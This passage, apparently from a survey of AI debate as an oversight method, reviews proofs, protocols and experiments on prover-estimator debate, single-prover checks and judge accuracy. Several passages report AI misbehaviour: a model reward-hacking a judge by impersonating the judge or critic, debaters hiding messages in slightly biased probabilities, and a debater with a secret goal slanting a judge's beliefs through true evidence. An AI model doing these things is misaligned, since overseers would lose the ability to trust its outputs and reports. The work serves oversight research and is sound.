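3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
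4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the main claim would then hold. If the result is higher or lower than Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference, multiplied by the stake for that round. If it goes the other way, she loses that amount.
5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round. It becomes the current claim, along with Bob's probability for it, and the debate returns to step 2.
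6. In the last round, human judgement decides whether the current claim is true. Alice gains or loses the difference between this verdict and Bob's probability, depending on whether she predicted the direction correctly.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes grow by a constant factor each round and are highest when the human decides. If Bob gives a false probability at the start, he must either contradict it later, which lets Alice profit from the inconsistency, or keep to it until the human decides against him. Because the stakes grow, he then loses more than he gained earlier.

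### The 100 subclaims under the new rules

Suppose the stakes grow fourfold at each step and Alice splits the claim only once. The opening payment is then worth up to 1/16, the consistency check up to 1/4, and the human verdict up to 1.

Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims. All of them must be true for the claim to hold, but one is false. Bob knows that the claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0, and Alice gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. That is consistent with his first answer, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She picks a subclaim and says that the 99% chance Bob gave it of being true is too low. In 99 debates out of 100, the human finds that the subclaim is true and she gains 0.01. In the remaining debate it is false and she loses 0.99, so her average gain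 is zero.

The paper's technical overview makes the same argument for any number of subclaims. With n subclaims, Bob's probability for the one Alice chooses will probably be off by only 1/n, and she cannot find the one where his probability is badly wrong.

Bob has to describe how the subclaims are related, not just give each one 99%. If he treated them as independent, there would be a 37% chance that all 100 are true, which contradicts the 0% he gave the main claim. Alice could then expect to gain about 0.09 from the consistency check.

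Now suppose the claim is true, but its proof still needs all 100 steps. Bob can respond in the same way. Alice picks a step, the human confirms it, and she gains 0.01. If Bob had accepted the claim at the start, he would have given her 1/16, or 0.0625, so he does better by casting doubt on a correct proof.

This tactic fails against robust arguments. The paper's example is a literature review that asks whether most studies found a drug effective. Suppose 60 of 90 did. To remove the majority, Bob has to discount 15 of the 60. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he gives each favourable study a 75% chance of holding up. Alice picks one, the human confirms it, and she gains 0.25, so Bob loses less if he accepts the claim.

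| Alice's argument | Bob's reply | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, 100 steps, one hidden flaw | Rejects the claim and gives each step 99% | 0 |
| True claim, 100 steps, all of them needed | Rejects the claim and gives each step 99% | 0.01 |
| True claim, supported by 60 of 90 studies | Accepts the claim | 0.0625 |

The difference between the true and false 100-step arguments is 0.01, no better than a challenger would achieve by picking steps at random. The protocol stops the liar from benefiting, but it does so by treating a fragile true argument almost as badly as a false one.

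### What the theorem guarantees

Stability distinguishes the drug review from the 100-step proof. Suppose Bob's probability of being wrong about each subclaim is at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the main claim then comes out wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however his errors are related. The drug review has ρ = 4, because doubts of 25% about each favourable study can overturn it. The 100-step proof has ρ = 100, because doubts of 1% about each step can overturn it. The designers choose ρ in advance, and the stakes grow by the same factor.

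If d is the number of times the debaters split a claim, the main theorem gives two guarantees:

- **Completeness:** if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim that could come up and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob, not too much larger than Alice, who limits her average payoff to p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the probability that her answer is correct, and η is a small margin that the designers choose. If she always lies, she earns at most η.

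The theorem allows both completeness conditions to fail on a small fraction of questions. Soundness does not require stability, and it holds even when Alice's subclaims are too hard for anyone to answer.

The soundness proof relies on computational indistinguishability, which means that no test limited to a given amount of computation can tell two things apart much better than chance. In the example, one subclaim is false and 99 are true, while Bob gives each a 99% probability of being true. His probabilities are wrong for every subclaim, but Alice cannot exploit this because she cannot tell which one is false.

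To show that a suitable Bob always exists, the proof constructs him by repeated correction. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Each correction then adjusts his probabilities to remove one way Alice could tell them from the truth. The number of corrections is limited, so the finished Bob is fairly small. But nobody could carry out this procedure on a hard question, because each correction requires knowing the truth, so training would have to find a good Bob some other way.

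Bob also has to be able to consult Alice's abilities many times. He cannot be much weaker than Alice, though the judge may be much weaker than both. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. With 100 subclaims, this factor is about 10^90. The simple example avoids this only because Bob can follow an easy rule. A practical debate would need to split each claim into a few parts at a time. Splitting claims into five parts in each of three rounds would cover 125 final claims, with a factor of 32,768.

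A second theorem draws a conclusion about training from these guarantees. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium from game theory, in which one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that does best once the other, the follower, has responded as well as possible. Alice has to lead because the proof constructs Bob's strategy as a response to a particular strategy of Alice's. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

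At such an equilibrium, Alice gives the right answer with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is now a target error rate. The conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4, three rounds of splitting and ε = 1%, Alice would be right at least 95% of the time, but this requires the argument to be stable, and Alice to know the answers to all its subclaims, on all but about 1 in 25,600 questions.

### The cost of instability

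If Alice can only offer an unstable argument for a true answer, the protocol may fail to reward her for it, but it still gives her no reward for lying. Developers can see the failure because Alice's average payoff stays below the level that the theorem guarantees for honest, stable arguments. They lose a useful answer without trusting a false one, which is why the paper says that stability matters for usefulness rather than safety.

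This excludes mathematical proofs, for example, because one wrong step can ruin a proof however many steps are right. Setting ρ to 100 would admit the 100-step proof, but the guaranteed reward for honesty would fall to 1 in 10,000. Developers would also need around 100 debates to get a useful training signal, about as many as with a challenger who picks at random. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. That would help with mathematics, but a plan or a program can also depend on every one of its parts, and often nobody can write it in Lean.

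Another option is to make an argument more stable by collecting several pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. This works only if the evidence is independent, which the protocol does not check, so with this technique a mistaken assumption of independence does threaten safety. For example, ten studies that all used the same faulty data could produce a wrong majority.

The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The paper proves that the rewards favour correct answers overall, but not that the judge can identify the honest debater in every case.

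When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol, Barnes commented that the technical work was impressive but should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness. A judge can already avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is doing so without rejecting good arguments. The 100-step example supports this view. The theorem gives a precise version of the exception that Barnes and Christiano had described in words, for arguments that hold unless they have many flaws. It is still unknown how many important questions have such arguments. Irving, a co-author of the theorem, said in 2026 that there was still no good solution.

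### The error in the theorem

The main theorem in the earlier preprint was wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors. The error involved the definition of stability, which had used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to other subclaims. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true considered alone.

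In the 100-step proof, Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true, so his marginal error is 1%. But he also says that exactly one step is false. If the first 99 steps are true, he must be certain that the last one is false, and his conditional error is 100%. A condition that considers only small conditional errors does not cover Bob, although he can cast doubt on the whole proof with a small marginal error on each step. The corrected condition covers him, but fewer arguments meet it because, for the same ρ, it has to hold against more patterns of error.

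The basic protocol survived, as did the claim that honest provers with stable arguments can win. But for about a year the published theorem used the wrong definition of a stable argument, which experimenters would need to predict where the protocol works. Anyone who had sorted test questions by the old definition could have expected success on arguments that Bob can defeat. A proof's reliability depends on how well it has been checked, and human readers can miss a mistake like this. The prover-estimator paper includes no Lean proof like the one for doubly-efficient debate, although its acknowledgements include a joking thanks to Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions.

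### An attempt to train it

Only one published experiment appears to have tested the protocol. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. They mostly used a model with 1 billion parameters, with further runs at 3 billion and 8 billion. Stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. As the theory recommends, Guan and Hou updated the estimator more often than the prover, five times for each prover update.

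The models learned almost nothing. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%.

Guan and Hou argue that the protocol's incentives do not easily produce good play under ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the failure is not just a matter of scale. Their evidence is weak. The smallest model's prover received at most 20 updates and barely changed, so the experiment shows little about what a prover would learn if training worked. The estimator also learned from a separate accuracy measure rather than from the theorem's payoffs. Guan and Hou say that the results do not refute the protocol, and they list small models and shallow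 debates among the limitations. They did not measure obfuscation, so nobody has yet published a test of whether the protocol prevents the failure it was designed for.

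## Later proofs that question the assumptions of debate

Experiments exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, but theorists have also found weaknesses in debate by changing the assumptions of its proofs. In papers from the second half of 2026, they question whether developers will have a truthful opponent, whether debaters can learn to win when the judge makes mistakes, and whether an honest debate is safe. These results concern mathematical models, so researchers still need experiments to find out whether real systems have the same weaknesses.

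### One prover instead of two debaters

Debate catches a false claim only if the other debater exposes it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi argue that this may be unrealistic because it requires two equally capable models with a reason to oppose each other, one of which must be truthful. They therefore ask how much a judge can check with a single untrusted model.

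Doubly-efficient debate already allows for debaters of unequal ability, because an honest debater who can carry out the whole check beats even a far stronger liar. But it still requires the liar's opponent to be honest.

A single model cannot replace that opponent on every task. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) studies computations that put t questions to a black box with random answers. It proves that for some of these computations, no single prover can reliably convince a verifier who asks far fewer than t questions. As with the single unfair clause among 10,000, a few questions will probably miss the one false answer that changes the result. More rounds of conversation do not help, and neither does limiting a cheating prover's computing power. The failure of such limits is surprising because, without a black box, they let cryptographers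 check a t-step computation in time that grows only as a power of log t.

Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid this result by restricting the tasks. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers change. If a changed answer leads to different questions later, the computation continues with those, and only the changed answers count towards the limit. Spot checks then become useful, because a cheat has to falsify many answers to change the result. Their cheapest protocol has four steps:

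1. The model carries out the whole task and records every question for human judgement, with its predicted answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so it cannot alter the record later.
2. The model proves, by an established cryptographic method, that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The model reveals them, and a person answers the same questions.
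4. The verifier accepts if every answer matches.

The number of human judgements is therefore O(1/ε). If ε is 1%, a person answers 200 questions, however long the task is. A record with more than 1% false answers passes all 200 checks at most 13% of the time, and asking 460 questions would reduce that to 1%. For the 10,000-step contract check, 200 questions at five minutes each take about 17 hours, compared with 833 hours for a full check and five minutes in a debate. This guarantee also assumes that the cheat cannot break the cryptography. Another protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi withstands cheats with unlimited computing power, but it needs more human judgements when later questions depend on earlier answers.

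The contract check is not robust if one unfair clause makes the whole contract unacceptable. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against random slips, but it does not make the contract check robust by their definition. If the same number of lawyers vote on each of 10,000 clauses, changing half the votes on one clause, only 1 in 20,000 of all the votes, can change the result. The protocol would need about 40,000 questions, which is more than a full check by one lawyer. The protocol suits the drug review much better. If 60 of 90 studies found the drug effective, changing any 14 answers would not change the majority, and about 13 questions would be enough.

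Robustness is stricter than stability, the condition in prover-estimator debate. Robustness concerns how many answers are wrong, while stability concerns how likely each one is to be wrong. If each answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the chance that more than a fraction ε of them are wrong is at most δ/ε. An ε-robust argument with one layer of subclaims is therefore always stable, with ρ at most 1/ε. But a stable argument need not be robust. Suppose a claim has 100 subclaims and depends on only one of them. The claim is wrong exactly as often as that subclaim, so ρ is 1, but changing that one answer reverses the result. Prover-estimator debate may therefore handle some tasks that the single-prover protocol cannot. The single-prover protocol has the advantage when an argument is 1% robust but ρ is close to 100, because prover-estimator debate then gives an honest prover almost no reward.

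Human error can cause the last step of the protocol to reject a true claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that the proofs for both debate and single provers treat human judgements as correct by definition. In their own model the human checker can make mistakes, so each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a lawyer agrees with the model's correct predictions 99% of the time, an honest record would pass all 200 checks only 13% of the time. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but would then need more questions to distinguish dishonesty from human error.

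*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses cryptographic signatures in place of debate's opponent and its robustness assumption. Whoever answers a question signs the answer, and the model proves that it has a signed answer for every question in the task. The verifier then has little work to do, but every question still has to be answered. The method would therefore be more practical when the answers come from databases or laboratory instruments than when they come from lawyers.

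| What the method relies on | Human judgements for a 10,000-step task |
|---|---|
| An honest opponent who can find the false step | 1 |
| A result that survives any 1% of answers changing | 200 |
| Signed answers from a trusted person | 10,000 |

Chen, Kalai and Xi call for research on which realistic tasks are robust. Researchers could take tasks that combine many recorded human judgements, change 1% of the judgements, and recompute the result. They should test the most damaging changes as well as random ones, because the definition of robustness covers every possible pattern of errors. Some tasks may fail this test. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

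A different experiment could test the assumption that a debater will face a truthful opponent. Researchers could plant errors in one debater's answers and count how often the other exposes them, first with two copies of the same model and then with models from different companies. If copies miss many more errors, the assumption fails for debate between copies, which developers would find easiest to use.

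### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

Most proofs about debate describe perfect play and leave out how the debaters learn it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model that learning. In each round, one debater proposes a yes-or-no answer to a new question, the two debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know which rules the judge might be using, but not which one the judge is using, and they never see the true answers. Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

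They first show that rewarding debaters for winning can fail. Some arguments are irrefutable, and an opponent who faces one in every round always loses. All of the opponent's strategies therefore have the same worst-case result, including never objecting to anything. In one example, the proposing debater has a one-in-four chance of starting with a wrong answer, which such an opponent never challenges, and then repeating it forever. The proposing debater still loses at most 1.5 debates on average, so experimenters cannot treat a low rate of lost debates as evidence of correct answers. If the opponent is penalized only for losing debates it could have won, the expected number of wrong answers in this example falls to at most 1.5.

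Even with this better penalty, adversarial debaters can fail where cooperative ones succeed. In one example, the debaters don't know the answer to one special question, but the judge's verdict on it is always correct, whatever they say. The answer to every other question is "no", but to defend that answer against a hostile opponent, the proposer has to guess a separate hidden bit for each question. The proposer can therefore lose half of these debates however well it plays. A strategy that always guesses at random on the special question has the same worst case, so it counts as optimal. If the special question comes up every time, this strategy is wrong half the time, while cooperative debaters learn the answer from the first verdict and make at most one mistake.

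Lechner and colleagues describe this as a case where adversarial debaters cannot learn, but their proof shows only that minimising the worst case does not guarantee learning. A proposer that remembered the first verdict would have the same worst case, so it would also count as optimal. Cooperative debaters also need a shared goal of finding the correct answer, and oversight cannot assume that a model has this goal. The example is a better reason to study training objectives than to abandon adversarial debate.

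Their result about unreliable judges gives more reason for caution. Lechner and colleagues prove that if the best cooperative debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, and the actual judge gives k wrong verdicts, then for some tasks every way of learning leads to on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answer after most rounds and a wrong one after k of them, the learner makes about k mistakes, plus lower-order terms.

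Suppose d is 20 and the judge is wrong in 100 of 10,000 debates, or 1%. If we ignore constants, an ordinary learner would make about 165 mistakes, an error rate below 2%. The debaters would make about 2,000, an error rate of about 20%.

The proof uses a single question and 4d possible arguments. If the answer is yes, exactly one argument convinces the judge, and if it is no, none does. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so with a reliable judge they need 2d rounds to learn the answer. Until then, they alternate between yes and no and make d mistakes. But if the judge wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first k times, the debaters have to try every argument more than k times before they can rule out a yes. A few wrong verdicts are so harmful because each one can reject the only evidence for the correct answer.

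Here the wrong verdicts come at the worst possible moments, which may be too pessimistic for an honest but careless judge. Random errors can also prevent learning if they are common enough. In another example, debaters with a reliable judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. If a random third of the verdicts are wrong, the debaters learn nothing from them and are wrong half the time. A learner who saw the answers directly, with a third of them wrong, could soon find the truth by taking the majority. Lechner and colleagues also give a method for cooperative debaters that limits the damage to at most 16kd mistakes on average.

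An experiment could show which case is closer to real training. Researchers could train debaters on questions with known answers, using an automatic judge that is otherwise reliable, and reverse 1%, 2% or 5% of its verdicts. In some runs they would reverse verdicts at random, and in others they would reverse ones that correctly reject a false argument. If the debaters' final error rate stays close to the judge's, the d × k bound matters little in practice. If it is several times higher, experiments that measure only the judge's accuracy before training can badly overestimate how well debate will work.

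Debate's developers had already acknowledged that judges make systematic errors, and UK AISI had suggested designing debates that tolerate a small fraction of such errors. Lechner and colleagues also cite two earlier papers with more optimistic theory about training, which give efficient training rules under which the debaters' average play approaches an equilibrium. But those papers assume that the equilibrium answer is correct, and their debaters do not have to learn how the judge decides.

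### Honest debaters with hidden aims

Debate is supposed to make honesty the winning strategy, but many honest arguments may win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also points to poor maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but may also come to believe that poor maintenance was the cause, even though nobody debated that question.

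Holland and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describe such a debater as having two objectives. Among the strategies that still win often enough, it looks for the one that best serves its hidden objective. They apply this idea to the version of doubly-efficient debate in which people may disagree. The judge in that debate tolerates small inaccuracies in the probabilities Alice reports, so she can signal whether the hidden fact is true by raising them all slightly if it is and lowering them all slightly if it isn't.

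If K, the measure of how fragile the computation is, equals 1, Alice can shift each probability by an amount Δ of almost 1 in 2,400 while her chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. The information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the hidden fact is fully disclosed. Ignoring constants again, full disclosure takes about 6 million steps. This debate starts to save human effort only at about 20 million steps, so any debate long enough to save effort would also be long enough to reveal the fact.

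This theorem covers less than the bridge example. It measures how much information the transcript contains, not whether a judge notices it or changes their mind. The signal also consists of slightly inaccurate probabilities rather than a selection of true evidence. The theorem would matter most if the transcript could carry a message to another AI system able to read it. Holland and colleagues also give a simpler example that is closer to the bridge. A program has to find any one marked item in a list and can choose which half to search more often. Every answer it gives is correct, but the item's location can carry a message.

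Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy that also lets Bob object to a small bias that persists over a window of recent steps. A longer window lets him prove a smaller bias. The window must be longer than 256 steps for him to prove biases small enough to leave Alice's chance of winning almost unchanged. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, while an Alice with a detectable bias wins less than 1% of the time. But the judge now has to check the whole window instead of one step. Alice could also keep the average bias near zero by raising some probabilities and lowering others in a pattern agreed in advance. Holland and colleagues claim protection only against the strategy they studied.

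Chiesa and colleagues show that debate can also reveal information even when no debater has a hidden aim. Suppose a company wants to prove that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. If both debaters know the structure, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only one knows it, the other debater and the judge may need the structure to check the test results. They prove that for some computations no debate can avoid revealing such information, even if everyone follows the rules. If the test results are signed, the model can avoid this by proving that it has them without showing them.

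To test whether hidden aims matter in practice, researchers could give one debater a secret goal, such as blaming the maintenance crew, but allow it to make only true statements. They would ask judges what caused the damage before and after the debate, and compare their answers with those of judges who saw a debater without the goal. If verdicts on the bridge stayed equally accurate but opinions about the crew shifted, the assumption that honest debates are safe would fail. A second trial could test whether rewarding the opponent for pointing out slanted evidence removes the effect.

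Holland and colleagues present their result as a concern that complements UK AISI's sketch of a safety case, which does not rely on honest debate alone.

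## Experiments on debate with human and AI judges

Most experiments on debate measure whether judges pick the right answer more often after reading a debate. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Zhang and colleagues point out that everyday chatbot use has the same structure, since a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer and nobody argues against it.

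### Debates about hidden stories

After Barnes's physics debates, researchers turned to QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions that Guan and Hou later used for training. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for right and wrong answers in debates of one or two turns, before judges who had not read the whole passage. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues.

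In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only the passages of the story that debaters chose to quote. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same set-up with language models as debaters, added a tool that marked which quotations were genuine, and tested both human and AI judges.

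| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were people. Their AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates was repetition. Khan and colleagues used stronger debaters, which drafted 16 versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive. Selecting for persuasiveness made AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This result was encouraging for debate because training would also reward persuasiveness.

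A judge who cannot see the story fails mainly for lack of evidence, and anything that gets the right passage quoted will help. In a debate, two models with opposite interests search the story, so the decisive passage is more likely to come up. When human judges got a debate wrong in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the most common reason was that the debater arguing for the correct answer had made a weak case, usually by choosing quotations badly. AI judges that could read the story themselves scored 92.5%. These results may therefore measure how well debaters retrieve evidence, and be weak evidence on whether debate helps a judge check reasoning. A person supervising a superhuman system might have every document and still be unable to follow the argument.

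Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge could see everything. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the article was hidden, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. In the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, debate significantly helped only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5. It made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it hurt the weakest judge and the one that was the same model as the debaters.

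Beating consultancy is less impressive than it sounds, because the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%, however much the consultant knew. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in earlier work had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also ran open consultancy, in which consultants choose their own answers. A judge who believed every consultant would then score as well as the consultant, which would have been 84% on their text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge. Compared with open consultancy, debate made judges much better at catching a model that had chosen a wrong answer, and somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

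### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, avoids both problems because the judge sees the whole task and no model has to defend an answer it rejects. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. Another copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic.

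The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule for transforming grids. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the solution themselves.

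| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked the solution: consultancy | Judge checked the solution: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
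| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. The table gives a range for the larger Qwen pairing because a simpler judge prompt halved the gain.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to whether the critic gave the judge a "usable advantage". The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the three successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it.

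Debate's success depended on whether the critic could check solutions better than the judge could. All the debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the pairings where debate failed, so this more obvious explanation did not fit the results.

Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points with debate, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. For training, approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad reasoning.

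Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer who wants labels for finished answers could therefore use a single independent critique, which is cheaper than a full debate. Elasky and colleagues limit this conclusion to labelling, because rebuttals might still help in training.

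They also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a law, though they can support a hypothesis. The successful pairings used the most capable models, so general ability could explain the split as well as the critic's advantage does. Both parts of the condition failed together, so nobody can tell from these data whether one part alone would be enough. They worked out the condition after seeing which pairings succeeded.

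Still, this condition is a better forecast than most in this field, because developers can measure how well a critic and a judge classify solutions before running any debates, and a sixth pairing could prove the condition wrong. But the measurement requires questions with known answers, which nobody has where oversight matters most.

### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, compares human and AI judges on the same material. It reports five experiments with a total of 507 human participants and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. Each judge chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half the participants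 began with a false general belief about the topic.

Debate significantly raised people's accuracy, from 41% to 58%. Accuracy stayed about the same with consultancy, at 51% before and 49% after. When people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, 58% were right, which was not significantly better than guessing.

The human result is promising but less secure than the paper's title suggests. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups that small, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started well below 50% on a two-option question, so some of its improvement may only be a return to the level of guessing. Another group, which later discussed its verdicts, went from 52% to 63% after reading debates. That change is in the same direction, but it was not significant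 after correction for multiple tests, and the discussion produced no further improvement.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, just short of statistical significance, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, slightly below chance.

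Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to start with a false belief, to make them more like mistaken people. With these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if they met strong enough reasons, so the results may show how each model handled conflicting instructions more than how it changes its mind.

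The commercial models could already answer most of the questions, with starting scores of 85% to 93%, so they had much less room to improve than people did. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, where neither kind of judge could know the story, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and AI judges. AI judges seem to be reasonable stand-ins for people when both lack the same evidence, but poor ones when the models have relevant knowledge that people lack.

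AI judges are attractive because they cost little. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about 5 million model calls, a scale no study with human judges could match. Researchers can sensibly use AI judges to compare many versions of debate and then test the best ones on people. They should not drop a version only because it didn't help AI judges, since the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study did improve.

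Developers may also use an AI model as the judge during training, in which case its failures are direct evidence about the method. Several proofs about debate come with the suggestion to correct unreliable judgements by majority vote, but this works only if the judges make different mistakes, so adding copies of the same model may not help. When Carro and colleagues expanded a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 judges from three copies to seven, its majority vote did not improve significantly.

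### Training the debaters

All these experiments used existing models prompted to debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training on the judge's verdicts has converged. A debater that has never been rewarded for winning may miss the best argument for the truth or the best way to mislead the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a version of Llama, Meta's open model, to debate QuALITY questions. They first trained an AI judge to give well-calibrated probabilities, so that a consultant could not easily persuade it. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge became more accurate. Michael said in his talk that debate was the only method tested for which this improvement was significant. But the judge could not see the story, so better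 retrieval could again account for the gain.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) used selection to imitate training. The research group sampled 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then calculated how accurate a proposer would be if it always submitted whichever of several solutions the judge rated highest. Without a critic, this selection lowered accuracy on programming problems because the judge rated some wrong solutions highly. Adding a critic prevented the drop, and selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. The main results came from only 28 questions, which cost about $500 each.

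In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a much stronger model with reinforcement learning. The model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to solve competition mathematics problems. Its reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The experiment compared three kinds of training:

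- **AI feedback:** the model, as Alice, writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- **Debate:** the same model also plays Bob, who writes a short critique of Alice's solution before the judge decides. Whatever share of the judge's votes Alice loses, Bob gains.
- **Correct answers:** a program compares Alice's answer with the known one, which shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect supervision.

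With AI feedback alone, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% with AI feedback, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

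The gain of two percentage points is small, and it comes from three runs with AI feedback, four with debate and one with correct answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reasonably consider the stability more important. On tasks without known answers, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they cannot stop training at the peak.

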